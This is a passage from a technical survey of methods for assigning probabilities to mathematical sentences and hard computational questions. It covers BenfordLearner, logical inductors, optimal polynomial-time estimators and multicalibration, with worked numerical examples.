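For example, suppose the learner has to judge a new sentence of the form "g(n) = 1", where n is even. The value of g(n) is 0 for every odd n. For even n, it takes far too long to compute, and the values look like tosses of a fair coin. So a quarter of all sentences of this form are true, but half of those with even n are. Suppose also that the only classes available are "all n", which takes a 10-bit program, and "even n", which takes a 12-bit program. The theorem prover has already settled 100 million of the sentences with even n.

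If P is 1/4, the challenger chooses "even n". Both of the defender's replies leave the same overlap, in which F is 1/2. The second part of the score is then 0.25 × 10,000 / (12 × 1.71), or about 122. If P is 1/2, the challenger's best choice is "all n", but the defender replies with "even n" and the score is 12. Probabilities slightly below 1/2 also score 12, so the learner returns about 0.48. This error shrinks as the prover settles more sentences.

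This is the specificity rule with a time limit. The frequency in "even n" overrides the frequency in "all n" because the class is narrower, but a narrower class takes precedence only if a short program can recognise its members in time. In the conference version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe the method as a search for a simple reference class that passes tests of pseudorandomness.

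Both players are penalized for long programs. Without the defender's penalty, any P would be safe, because the defender could name a class that contains only N. The prover has settled no cases in that class, so Q is 0 and the second part of the score vanishes. But writing down N usually takes about log N bits, so the penalty for this reply grows with N, whereas "even n" always takes 12 bits.

The challenger's penalty prevents a subclass from refuting a correct P by chance. Suppose a 30-bit program picks out nine settled sentences with even n, all true. If P = 1/2, the second part of the score is 0.5 × 3 / (30 × 0.89), or about 0.06, which is too small to matter when K(X) is at least 10. A subclass can refute P only if it is simple for its size and its frequency differs from P over many cases.

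The sentences that the theorem prover can prove within the time limit also form a class, and every sentence in it is true, so in the long run BenfordLearner gives these sentences probabilities close to 1. The class containing only the case at hand is uninformative only when nobody can work out its frequency in time.

However, BenfordLearner takes longer than the programs it considers. There are about N values of P, up to N programs for each of the two players and up to N sentences to check, so the algorithm may have to run about N⁴ simulations, or about a trillion for the thousandth sentence. Its running time is on the order of T(N)·N⁴·log T(N), while the programs that pick out the classes are limited to T(N). The result therefore does not show that BenfordLearner's estimates are the best possible for the time it uses.

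### Why the estimates converge

Suppose S is an irreducible pattern with probability p, a program Z recognises its members, and N belongs to S. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a probability P close to p keeps a low score and any other P eventually gets a higher one.

If P is the nearest multiple of 1/N below p, the defender can always choose Z. The overlap between Z and the challenger's choice is then always a subset of S that a program can recognise in time. Because S is an irreducible pattern, the frequency in this subset is close to p, and the score divides the difference by the same factors that appear in the bound. The score therefore stays below the constant C = K(Z) + c, however large N becomes.

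Now suppose that P differs from p by at least some small amount ε. The challenger chooses Z. To keep the score below C, the defender needs a program of fewer than C bits, of which there are finitely many. Some accept only finitely many members of S, so they do not accept N once N is large enough. For each of the others, the number Q of settled cases grows without limit as N grows, and F approaches p. The difference between F and P stays close to ε or larger, while √Q / √(log log Q) grows without limit, so the score eventually exceeds C. From some N onwards, the learner therefore returns a probability within ε of p. Since this holds for every ε, its answers converge to p.

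### A failed attempt based on Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant had first tried a more familiar approach, *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. It has no time limit, so it would end up using a theorem prover to predict mathematical sentences, which is too slow to be useful.

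The time-limited version in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, and the programs may toss coins. It discards any program that fails to answer every question settled so far correctly and in time, and uses the first program that passes to answer the new question.

There was a good argument that this would work. If a program gives poor probabilities for the Benford sentences, changing it to answer "true" to them with probability 0.301 makes it slightly longer but more likely to answer them all correctly, and this advantage grows without limit as the number of questions increases. Garrabrant reports that the method passes a weaker test, in which only the Benford sentences matter. It probably fails when other sentences matter too, because a program is kept only if all its answers are right, which favours programs that make new answers agree with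 their earlier guesses.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives a numerical example. Let f be a function whose value at n takes 2ⁿ steps to compute. To anyone with less time, its values look like tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. The task is to predict a sequence E, with n² steps allowed for the value at position n. E equals f at even positions. At the odd position 2k + 1, E is 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ, and 0 if they are equal.

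Take k = 3. E(7) is 1 if f(7) and f(1000) differ, and E(1000) is just f(1000). When a program has to predict E(7), it has 49 steps and cannot compute either value of f. Each value is 1 with probability 1/3, independently of the other, so they differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, and the right estimate is 4/9. When the program has to predict E(1000), it has a million steps, enough to compute f(7) but far too few to compute f(1000), so the right estimate is 1/3.

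Suppose f(7) is 0. Then E(7) and E(1000) must be equal. A program that guesses 1 at position 7 and 0 at position 1000 is certain to be wrong once. If it repeats its first guess, it gets both answers right whenever the first was right. A program that makes a fresh guess each time, with the correct probability of 1/3, often gets the first answer right and the second wrong. Over many values of k, the programs that repeat their guesses displace those that give the correct probability.

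The method therefore predicts a 1 at position 1000 with probability 4/9. If f(7) is 1, the surviving programs reverse their earlier guess, and the probability is 5/9. But a guess made without information about f(1000) is not evidence about its value, so neither probability is justified.

BenfordLearner avoids the problem because its programs only choose classes. They make no guesses that they would later have to match, and the frequency in one class does not depend on answers to questions outside it. Garrabrant suspected that any method that scores whole programs by their correct answers, as the Solomonoff-style method does, must fail the Benford test, but did not prove that the Solomonoff-style method fails when it has to predict every sentence of set theory.

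The difficulty comes from delay. Computing E(7) takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the program has to answer question 1000 long before anybody can check its answer to question 7. *Subsequence Induction Draft* describes a repair for the case where each correct answer arrives before the next question. A program may answer only a subsequence of questions that it chooses, and the method treats it as if it had given the combined forecast on the rest. According to *Bounded Solomonoff Induction Three Difficulty Settings*, this works almost completely in that setting, but one of the most valuable properties becomes provably impossible once answers can be delayed.

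### What the theorem assumes

The convergence theorem applies to irreducible patterns, and nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form one. If W accepts every sentence in the set, the definition requires the overall frequency to approach log₁₀2. Even this is a conjecture for 3↑ⁿ3, according to a footnote in the 2016 version of the paper.

Similar questions about simpler sequences are also hard. In 2018, Cai and colleagues described Benford's law as unproved for the sequence 2^(2ⁿ). Berger and Hill discuss the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, …, in which each number is the square of the previous one plus 1. If the starting number is drawn at random from a continuous range, the law holds with probability 1, but it fails for infinitely many starting numbers, and no theory determines whether 1 is one of them. According to *On Normality Preserving Operations* (2026), it also remains a formidable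 problem to prove that the digits of π occur equally often.

Irreducibility requires the right frequency and also that no fast program can find a better subclass. The usual reason for believing that this example is irreducible is that nobody knows of such a program and most comparable sequences seem to have none, which is itself an argument from a reference class. The theorem does not depend on the example, so anyone who doubts that it is irreducible can substitute another sequence that they believe to be pseudorandom.

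A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the limit and gives no bound on how large N must be before the estimates are good. For the Benford sentences, the wait would be impractically long. The first two sentences are false, because the first digits of 3↑3 and 3↑²3 are 2 and 7. Settling the third by any known method would take longer than any real computer could run, so the class has only two settled cases, with a frequency of 0. People who answer 0.301 for 3↑³3 are relying on the wider class of all powers of 3, where that frequency has been proved, much as Reichenbach advised when a narrow class lacks reliable statistics.

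The theorem also gives no guarantee for a sentence that belongs to no irreducible pattern, such as an isolated conjecture unlike anything already settled. It doesn't require the probabilities of different sentences to fit together either, so BenfordLearner may give a sentence and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this incoherence the main drawback of their approach. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, fixed this problem among others.

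### Sentences that nobody can settle

The definition of an irreducible pattern excludes sentences that ZFC neither proves nor refutes. BenfordLearner needs this exclusion because it stops counting at the first sentence the theorem prover cannot settle.

Stopping at the first unsettled sentence avoids a bias toward sentences that are quick to settle. Suppose half the sentences in a class are true, and the prover needs a minute to prove a true one and a day to refute a false one. After an hour, all the settled sentences are true, so a learner that skipped the rest would estimate a frequency of 1. A learner that stops at the first unsettled sentence counts every sentence before it, whether its proof was quick or slow. But if the tenth sentence in a class is undecidable, the count never exceeds nine.

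*Benford Test with Gaps* proposes a test for classes that contain such sentences. Suppose the sentences look as if they were true with probability p, false with probability q, and undecidable otherwise. A program passes if the probabilities it assigns approach the range from p to 1 − q. For example, when each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3, any answer between 1/3 and 2/3 is acceptable.

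No program M can always meet the alternative requirement of assigning the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences, which is 1/2 in this example. For any M, a counterexample starts with a sequence in which each outcome has probability 1/3 and alters it so that the nth sentence, if it was undecidable, becomes true when M gives probabilities below 3/5 at least n times.

Suppose M goes below 3/5 only finitely often. Then only finitely many sentences change, the three outcomes keep their frequencies, and M should converge to 1/2. But then it would go below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction. So M goes below 3/5 infinitely often. Every undecidable sentence then becomes true, so two thirds of the sentences are true and the rest are false. M should therefore converge to 2/3, which it cannot do if it keeps going below 3/5.

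This argument does not rule out the weaker demand, because an M that converges to 2/3 is acceptable in both cases. When proposing it, Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that met even this weaker demand. Every method then known for passing the original test depended on stopping at the first unsettled sentence, and this seemed to prevent those methods from also giving coherent probabilities.

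## Logical induction and polynomial-time estimators, 2016

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replaced BenfordLearner's count of settled cases with a market in which each sentence's price serves as its probability. The prices are good if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) looked for the estimates with the smallest average error on questions drawn at random, leaving formal logic aside.

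### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner announces a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. A *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover, adds proved sentences to a list each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

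A *trader* is a program that takes the day number n and writes out orders for that day in time polynomial in n. The orders may depend on the prices so far. The trader's holdings give it a possible net worth under each assignment of true and false to sentences that agrees with the list of proved sentences and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worths, over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A computable sequence of prices meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no trader exploits it.

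Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks no more than $5 before then. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 under every remaining assignment, so each new purchase earns 50 cents, and the trader exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in total, even if the axioms settle neither A nor B. Traders can profit in the same way from a sentence and its negation whenever their prices add up to less than $1. This is why a logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, including those of undecidable sentences, where BenfordLearner had to stop counting.

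The criterion resembles Hacking's weaker form of coherence, under which someone could sell a bad bet without being incoherent if they had not yet worked out the relevant facts. Similarly, a logical inductor can misprice bets when it has not yet worked out the relevant facts, but only if no polynomial-time trader can use those facts to make unlimited profit.

### Constructing the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The difficulty is that traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to be set to account for those orders. For example, if a trader could buy the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would stop the trading. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys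 at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

Suppose first that there is only one trader. Consider a rule that adds the number of shares the trader orders of each sentence to that sentence's price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This rule maps a cube continuously to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most $1 in total.

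The algorithm then combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them and makes versions of each with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, scaling down any order that could lose more than the budget. On day n, it adds up the orders of the first n traders, with weight 2^(−k−b) for the kth trader's version with a budget of b dollars. If any trader exploited the market, so would one of its budgeted versions. The combined trader would then exploit the market too, since the other versions can lose at most $2 in total after weighting. But the market's prices keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

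These figures also limit each trader's winnings. If the kth trader's version with a budget of b dollars has gained G, then 2^(−k−b)·G − 2 is less than 1, so G is less than 3·2^(k+b). For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million.

### Betting on a narrower class

In the example used for BenfordLearner, g(n) is 0 for every odd n and looks like a fair coin toss for every even n. Suppose the market price of "g(n) = 1" on day n is 25 cents, to match the overall frequency. A trader who buys only when n is even pays 25 cents for shares that are worth 50 cents on average.

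Suppose also that the deductive process settles g(n) on day 2ⁿ. The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Its first bets could go as follows:

| Day of purchase | Sentence | Price | Day of settlement | Value of g(n) | Total profit after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | g(2) = 1 | 25¢ | 4 | 1 | 75¢ |
| 4 | g(4) = 1 | 25¢ | 16 | 0 | 50¢ |
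| 16 | g(16) = 1 | 25¢ | 65,536 | 1 | $1.25 |

The trader waits between bets to limit its risk. If it bought a share on every even day, then by day 65,536 it would hold 32,760 unsettled shares that had cost $8,190. They might all turn out to be worthless, and this possible loss would grow without limit.

The values of g look like coin tosses under any efficient selection, including the trader's choice of days, so half of the bets win in the long run. The trader gains 25 cents per bet on average, so its profit has no upper limit, and it loses only a finite amount in any losing streak at the start. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these bets at 25 cents.

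To keep its orders continuous, the trader might buy a whole share at 40 cents or less, 0.6 of a share at 42 cents, and nothing at 45 cents or more. Other traders have limits closer to 50 cents, and others sell when the price is too high, so the price for even n approaches 50 cents. For odd n, sellers push the price towards 0. The specificity rule thus follows from the traders' profits. A trader who knew each value of g(n) would make more money, but no polynomial-time program can compute these values in time.

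The general theorem concerns any sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a polynomial-time program can write out. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. A weighting gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and is admissible if a polynomial-time program can write out a continuous formula for each weight in terms of the market's prices so far. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every admissible weighting,

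(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

For such a sequence, the price of φₙ on day n also approaches p. A stronger version lets the frequency vary from sentence to sentence, which covers the alternation between 0 and 1/2 in the example. Unlike the definition of an irreducible pattern, this definition doesn't require the frequencies to converge at a particular rate. But it is more demanding in another way. The weights can depend on the inductor's own prices, which may take far more than polynomial time to compute, so the values of g have to look random even to someone who can see those prices.

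Many sequences are not pseudorandom, and for these Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result about bias. The bias on a selection of sentences is the average price minus the share that are true, using the same weights. On every admissible selection, the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. For example, if the share of true sentences among those priced between 70 and 80 cents converges, the limit lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

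The bias need not converge, because sentences can be true or false together. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each block has its own distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Nobody can compute the digits in time, so 50 cents is the right price for every sentence. But if the block of a million is true, at least 90% of all sentences up to its end are true. If the next block is false, at most 10% of all sentences up to its end are true. The prices look badly wrong at both points, although no trader could have predicted either block.

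The bias does converge to 0 on selections with enough feedback, meaning that a polynomial-time program can find out whether each selected sentence is true before the market has to price the next one. A version of the frequency theorem that tests only widely spaced selections also gives the right price for the blocks, 50 cents.

### Before and after the computation runs

Once the deductive process has settled a sentence such as "g(16) = 1", traders can make a riskless profit at any price other than the sentence's true value, so the price moves to 0 or 1. The earlier price of 50 cents was still reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n comes to match its expectation, that same day, of the sentence's price on a given later day. If the inductor gives equal probability to later prices of 0 and 1, its price now should be 50 cents.

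An inductor can also learn facts about programs that have not yet run. For example, a slow program might return 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. For each particular n, running the program proves the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2". Because these sentences are easy to write down, the inductor prices the nth one close to $1 by day n for all large enough n, even if the proof arrives much later. Otherwise, a trader could keep making a profit by buying them cheaply and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

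The prices of the three possible outputs also come to sum to about $1, even while nobody can tell which is right. If the output tends to be 2 whenever a quick helper program returns 17, traders can profit from that too. Running the helper takes little computation and places the input in a narrower class.

However, the inductor is faster than the deductive process only if we measure time in days. In *Inductive Coherence*, which studied an earlier and weaker criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues note that such a result is about the day by which a pattern appears in the probabilities. Computing that day's probabilities may take exponential time or longer. The market algorithm searches through possible prices and checks each set against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded. With 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. So in practice, someone who wanted the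 slow program's output could often get it sooner by running the program.

### Estimators for questions drawn at random

Kosoy's approach starts from questions that anyone can settle in a known amount of time. Suppose a friend sees a car with the number plate 7614829 and offers odds of ten to one against its being prime. After trial division by 2, 3 and 5, the formula used above for 2⁶⁷ − 1 gives a probability of a little over one in five that the number is prime. The bet breaks even at one in eleven, so it is reasonable to take it. This bet loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but such bets make money on average.

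To make "on average" precise, let x be a question of size k drawn from a fixed probability distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that returns a number P(x) in time polynomial in k. Kosoy requires its error to be nearly uncorrelated with every efficient test. That is, for every polynomial-time function S with bounded values,

E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))] ≈ 0,

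where E is the average over questions of size k, and "≈ 0" means that the left side shrinks at some specified rate as k grows.

A three-bit circuit that returns 1 only on 100 and 001 shows how the condition works when all eight inputs are equally likely. The constant estimate 1/4 fails the test "S is 1 if the second bit is 0, and 0 otherwise", because the circuit returns 1 on half of the inputs whose second bit is 0. An estimate of 1/2 when the second bit is 0, and 0 when it is 1, passes every test that reads the second bit and at most one other. It fails the test "S is 1 if the first and third bits differ, and 0 otherwise", because on the four inputs where those bits differ, the estimates add up to 1 and the outputs add up to 2. If tests can read all three bits, only the exact output passes every test.

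An estimator that meets the condition also has nearly the smallest mean squared error of any efficient program. For any competitor Q,

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)].

The difference Q − P is an efficient test, so the last term is close to 0, and Q cannot do noticeably better than P. Conversely, if the error of P were correlated with a test S, subtracting a small multiple of S from P would reduce the squared error. Kosoy calls a program with nearly the smallest error an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* and shows that it also nearly meets the correlation condition, although the allowed correlation may grow to the square root of the allowed excess error.

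Calibration follows from setting S to 1 when the estimate lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and to 0 otherwise. If a share α of the questions have estimates in this range, the left side of the condition is α times the gap between their average estimate and their frequency of "yes". If the left side is at most ε, the gap is at most ε/α. For ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.004 if a quarter of the questions fall in this range, but it can be as large as 0.1 if only 1% do. The same calculation applies to any class whose members an efficient program can recognise, so the estimates have to match the frequency in every such class, but only loosely in small ones. The singleton class contains such a tiny share of the questions that it has almost no influence.

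Two estimators that meet the condition must nearly agree. Their difference P₁ − P₂ is an efficient test, so it is almost uncorrelated with both errors, P₁ − f and P₂ − f. Subtracting one correlation from the other gives E[(P₁ − P₂)²] ≈ 0. The two may still differ widely on a few questions, but the limit on computation and the distribution together nearly determine the probabilities. Gaifman's coherence over a limited set of sentences did not constrain them this tightly.

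Sometimes a constant is the best estimate. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. A program is given such a function's output on a secret string x, along with a random string y of the same length, and must say whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd. If the function is one-to-one and truly one-way, no efficient program beats guessing by a noticeable margin, so 1/2 is an optimal estimate of the probability that the number is odd. In 2015 Kosoy had proved a similar result, for much the same reason, about an analogue of irreducible patterns, on which an earlier version of these estimators converges to the constant p. If the frequency of true answers is p in every class that an efficient program can pick out, the error of the constant p is uncorrelated with membership in any of those classes.

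### When an optimal estimator exists

Some problems have no optimal estimator, because of the same difficulty that arises with single questions. Suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer, and that this answer is hard to compute. For each size, either the program that always returns 0 or the one that always returns 1 is perfect. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as the better of the two at every size, so it has to be nearly perfect, which no efficient program can be.

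One solution is to allow *advice*, a short string that depends on the size of the questions but not on the question itself. If the advice's length grows logarithmically with the size, every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator, because the string can contain the best short program for that size. But finding that program may require a great deal of computation, or may even be impossible by computation.

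Kosoy's other existence theorem gives an estimator that needs no advice, as long as an efficient program can generate questions together with correct answers or unbiased estimates of those answers. This is often easy even when answering the questions is hard. For the one-way function, the generator picks x first, then computes both the question and the answer. The estimator generates many solved examples, runs every short program on them for a fixed time, and uses the program with the smallest squared error to answer the new question.

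Both theorems use a lenient definition of "nearly the smallest error". A competitor with polynomially more time may do much better at some time limits, but not at too many, because the squared error starts out bounded and cannot fall below 0. Kosoy therefore bounds a weighted sum of these gaps in error over all time limits.

| | Logical inductor | Optimal polynomial-time estimator |
|---|---|---|
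| Scope | all sentences of a formal theory | one kind of question, drawn from a fixed distribution |
| What limits the classes | a trader must choose its bets in time polynomial in the day number | a test must run in time polynomial in the size of the question |
| Guarantee at a finite time | none for the prices on any particular day | average error near the best possible, up to a term that shrinks overall |
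| Cost of an estimate | computable, with no practical limit | polynomial, not counting the cost of finding any advice |
| Existence | for every deductive process | with advice, or with a generator of solved examples |

### What a limit tells us about one sentence today

Both proposals judge a method by its long-run behaviour, and one can object that this does not constrain the probability somebody needs today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that supports this objection for logical inductors, namely that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. The criterion therefore allows any price for any sentence today. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23, including that of "1 + 1 = 2".

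No one can calculate how long to wait, either. If a program could compute the day by which the price of any provable sentence must have risen above a given level, it could also decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do in arithmetic. It would search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, and it would find one or the other because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below $1 by some margin. The inductor also has no means of directing its effort, so no one can make it concentrate on one sentence.

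Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. They compare it with Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run either but which shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. They suggest trying a similar approach in a limited domain, with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices, but leave open whether it would work.

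A more direct reply is that the algorithm does not construct the market with absurd prices on day 23, even though that market meets the criterion. The algorithm's market limits each trader's total winnings from the start. If the trader that bets on even n is twentieth on the list and has a budget of $1, it can win at most $6.3 million. At 25 cents a bet, that allows about 25 million bets at the wrong price. But by day one million the deductive process has settled only nine values of g for even n, so the limit is too weak to help in this example. The limit also depends on the trader's place on an arbitrary list.

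Part of the objection is impossible for any method to meet, because no probability can be tested on a single question. But it is reasonable to ask for a guarantee about a finite class after a known amount of work.

Kosoy's estimator with solved examples comes closer to this. Suppose it compares all programs of up to 20 bits, with estimates between 0 and 1, on 20⁴ = 160,000 examples with exact answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, there is a 99% chance that the chosen program's mean squared error is within 0.016 of the best program's. The comparison takes about 340 billion program runs. The guarantee covers only the average over the distribution, so the estimates in a small class can still be far from the frequency in that class.

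## Predictors that pass every cheap statistical test, 2018 onward

Kosoy required an estimate's error to be nearly uncorrelated with every efficient test as the questions grow. Complexity theorists had already proved a related result in 2009 for a finite set of questions, with a limit on the number of steps needed. Since 2018, researchers studying fairness in machine learning have strengthened that result to get correct frequencies in many overlapping groups of people at once.

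### At most a hundred corrections

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that every function g with values between 0 and 1 has a simple substitute h that no test in a given family can tell from g by more than a margin ε. The function g may be a deterministic program that returns 0 or 1. A test f also assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 to the members of some class and 0 to everything else. The substitute h passes if, for every test f in the family,

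|E[f·(g − h)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. The proof constructs h as follows:

1. Start with h = 0 on every input.
2. Look for a test f for which E[f·(g − h)] is greater than ε. If the average is below −ε instead, use −f.
3. If there is such a test, add ε·f to h and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error by

E[(g − h)²] − E[(g − h − εf)²] = 2ε·E[f·(g − h)] − ε²·E[f²] > 2ε² − ε² = ε².

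The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² corrections, or 100 if ε = 0.1. If a correction pushes values of h below 0 or above 1, one can reset them to 0 or 1 respectively, which brings them closer to g because g lies between 0 and 1.

Take the three-bit circuit that returns 1 only on 100 and 001, with all eight inputs equally likely and ε = 0.1. The test "second bit is 0" triggers three corrections:

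| Corrections so far | h if the second bit is 0 | h if the second bit is 1 | E[f·(g − h)] | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.145 |

Now h passes every test that reads a single bit. Its estimate of 0.3 is still 0.2 below the true frequency of 1/2, but the margin of 0.1 allows this gap because the class contains only half of the inputs. h also passes the singleton test "the input is 100". Its error on that input is 0.7, but the input is only one of eight, so the test gives 0.0875. For a circuit with n input bits, singleton tests can force a correction only if ε is below 2⁻ⁿ, and the limit on the number of corrections is then more than 4ⁿ.

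The proof works however long g takes to compute. The substitute, h, is a weighted sum of at most 1/ε² tests, so if each test is a circuit with s gates, h needs on the order of s/ε² gates. For ε = 0.1, h therefore saves work only when g takes longer to compute than about a hundred tests.

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states the theorem in terms of coins. A tester receives a random input x together with either the true output g(x) or the result of tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability h(x). For any test of the permitted size, the probability of acceptance differs by at most ε between the two cases. A deterministic function therefore looks like a collection of biased coins, one for each input, to an observer with limited computation.

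This doesn't make h a close approximation to g. Suppose g is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and no test that takes little compute can separate the two halves. Then h = 1/2 passes every such test, although it is off by 1/2 on every input. But Trevisan and colleagues show that, when g only takes the values 0 and 1, no test in the family, used as a predictor, has an average error much below half that of h.

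They also show that h cannot, in general, be simpler than the tests. For any size s, some function looks random to all circuits of size s, but a somewhat larger circuit computes it exactly. A test that uses the larger circuit would distinguish this function from every substitute of size s.

Dwork and Tankala got around this by letting the size depend on g. If h fails a much larger test, one can build that test into h and then consider even larger tests. Each such change lowers the squared error by a fixed amount, so h can fail only a limited number of times. For a margin of 1/10, every function that returns 0 or 1 has a substitute of some size s that passes all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰. However, their bound on s is n to the power 10³⁰⁰, where n is the number of input bits.

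### Correct frequencies in every class

The 2009 condition only constrains averages over a class. If everyone in a class has a probability of 1/2, a predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half has the right average, but every prediction is wrong. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter condition called *multicalibration*.

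For a class S and a value v, let S_v be the members of S who receive the prediction v. A predictor is α-calibrated on S if we can set aside at most a fraction α of S so that the frequency among the remaining members of every S_v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of classes if it is α-calibrated on every class in the collection. The classes may overlap, and the collection may be very large. For example, it could contain every class that a small circuit can recognise.

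The concern behind this work was discrimination. A bank might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That prediction can be calibrated on the community as a whole but unfair to the members who are likely to repay. If a small circuit can identify those members from the bank's data, they form one of the classes, and the predictions must be calibrated for them too.

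Multicalibration does not require choosing a single reference class. In the rodeo example, a predictor whose averages are exactly right for the audience, the scouts and the Canadians must assign probability 1 to Alfred, the only Canadian scout, having paid. Its estimates add up to 9 for the scouts and 2 for the Canadians, but to only 10 for the whole audience, so the estimate for Alfred, which counts in both groups, must be 1 even if the predictor is not checked on the class that contains only him.

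Exact agreement matters here because, if each average can be off by 0.01, the expected number of payers in the audience of 1000 can be off by ten, and any estimate for Alfred from 0 to 1 is possible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore assume that every class contains at least some minimum share γ of all cases. Without this minimum, the singleton problem returns. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if every case has a class of its own, a multicalibrated predictor must give the true probability in each case, which for a deterministic program is the exact output.

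### What multicalibration costs

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone. It then repeatedly searches for a class S and a value v such that, among members of S with predictions near v, the frequency of the outcome is too far from the average prediction. It shifts those members' predictions by the difference. As in the 2009 proof, each shift lowers the squared error, which limits the number of shifts.

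If a circuit of size s can recognise each class, the finished predictor has a size on the order of s/(α⁴γ). The algorithm needs on the order of log|C|/(α^5.5·γ^1.5) examples with known outcomes, where |C| is the number of classes. For α = γ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the predictor has size 100,000·s and the algorithm needs 10 million·log|C| examples.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many examples are needed, up to logarithmic factors. It measures a predictor's error in a class by adding up the gaps between prediction and frequency, each weighted by the share of cases it affects, and then takes the largest error in any class. Reducing this error to ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for calibration on the whole population alone. For ε = 0.01, that is about a million instead of 10,000. By the same measure, the original algorithm's guarantee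 required about 1/ε⁷.

The lower bound comes from a construction with about 1/ε types of case, each with a slightly higher frequency than the last. A small collection of classes is enough to ensure that any multicalibrated predictor recovers these frequencies. Estimating one frequency to within ε takes roughly 1/ε² examples, and there are about 1/ε frequencies to estimate.

The number falls back to about 1/ε² if the number of classes stays fixed as ε shrinks. With k classes, the cases divide into at most 2ᵏ cells according to which classes they belong to, and one can measure the frequency in each cell. This is Reichenbach's rule with the overlaps as the narrowest classes. It works for five classes, which make at most 32 cells, but 40 classes can make about a trillion.

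When g is a program, each example with a known outcome comes from running it once. A predictor that takes a million runs to build is worth building only if those runs are already on record or it will be used for far more than a million estimates. Measuring a finished predictor's error also takes examples, and according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number needed grows as 1/ε² even with unlimited computation. Deductive estimates, which researchers began to formalise in 2022, use the structure of the program instead of its outputs.

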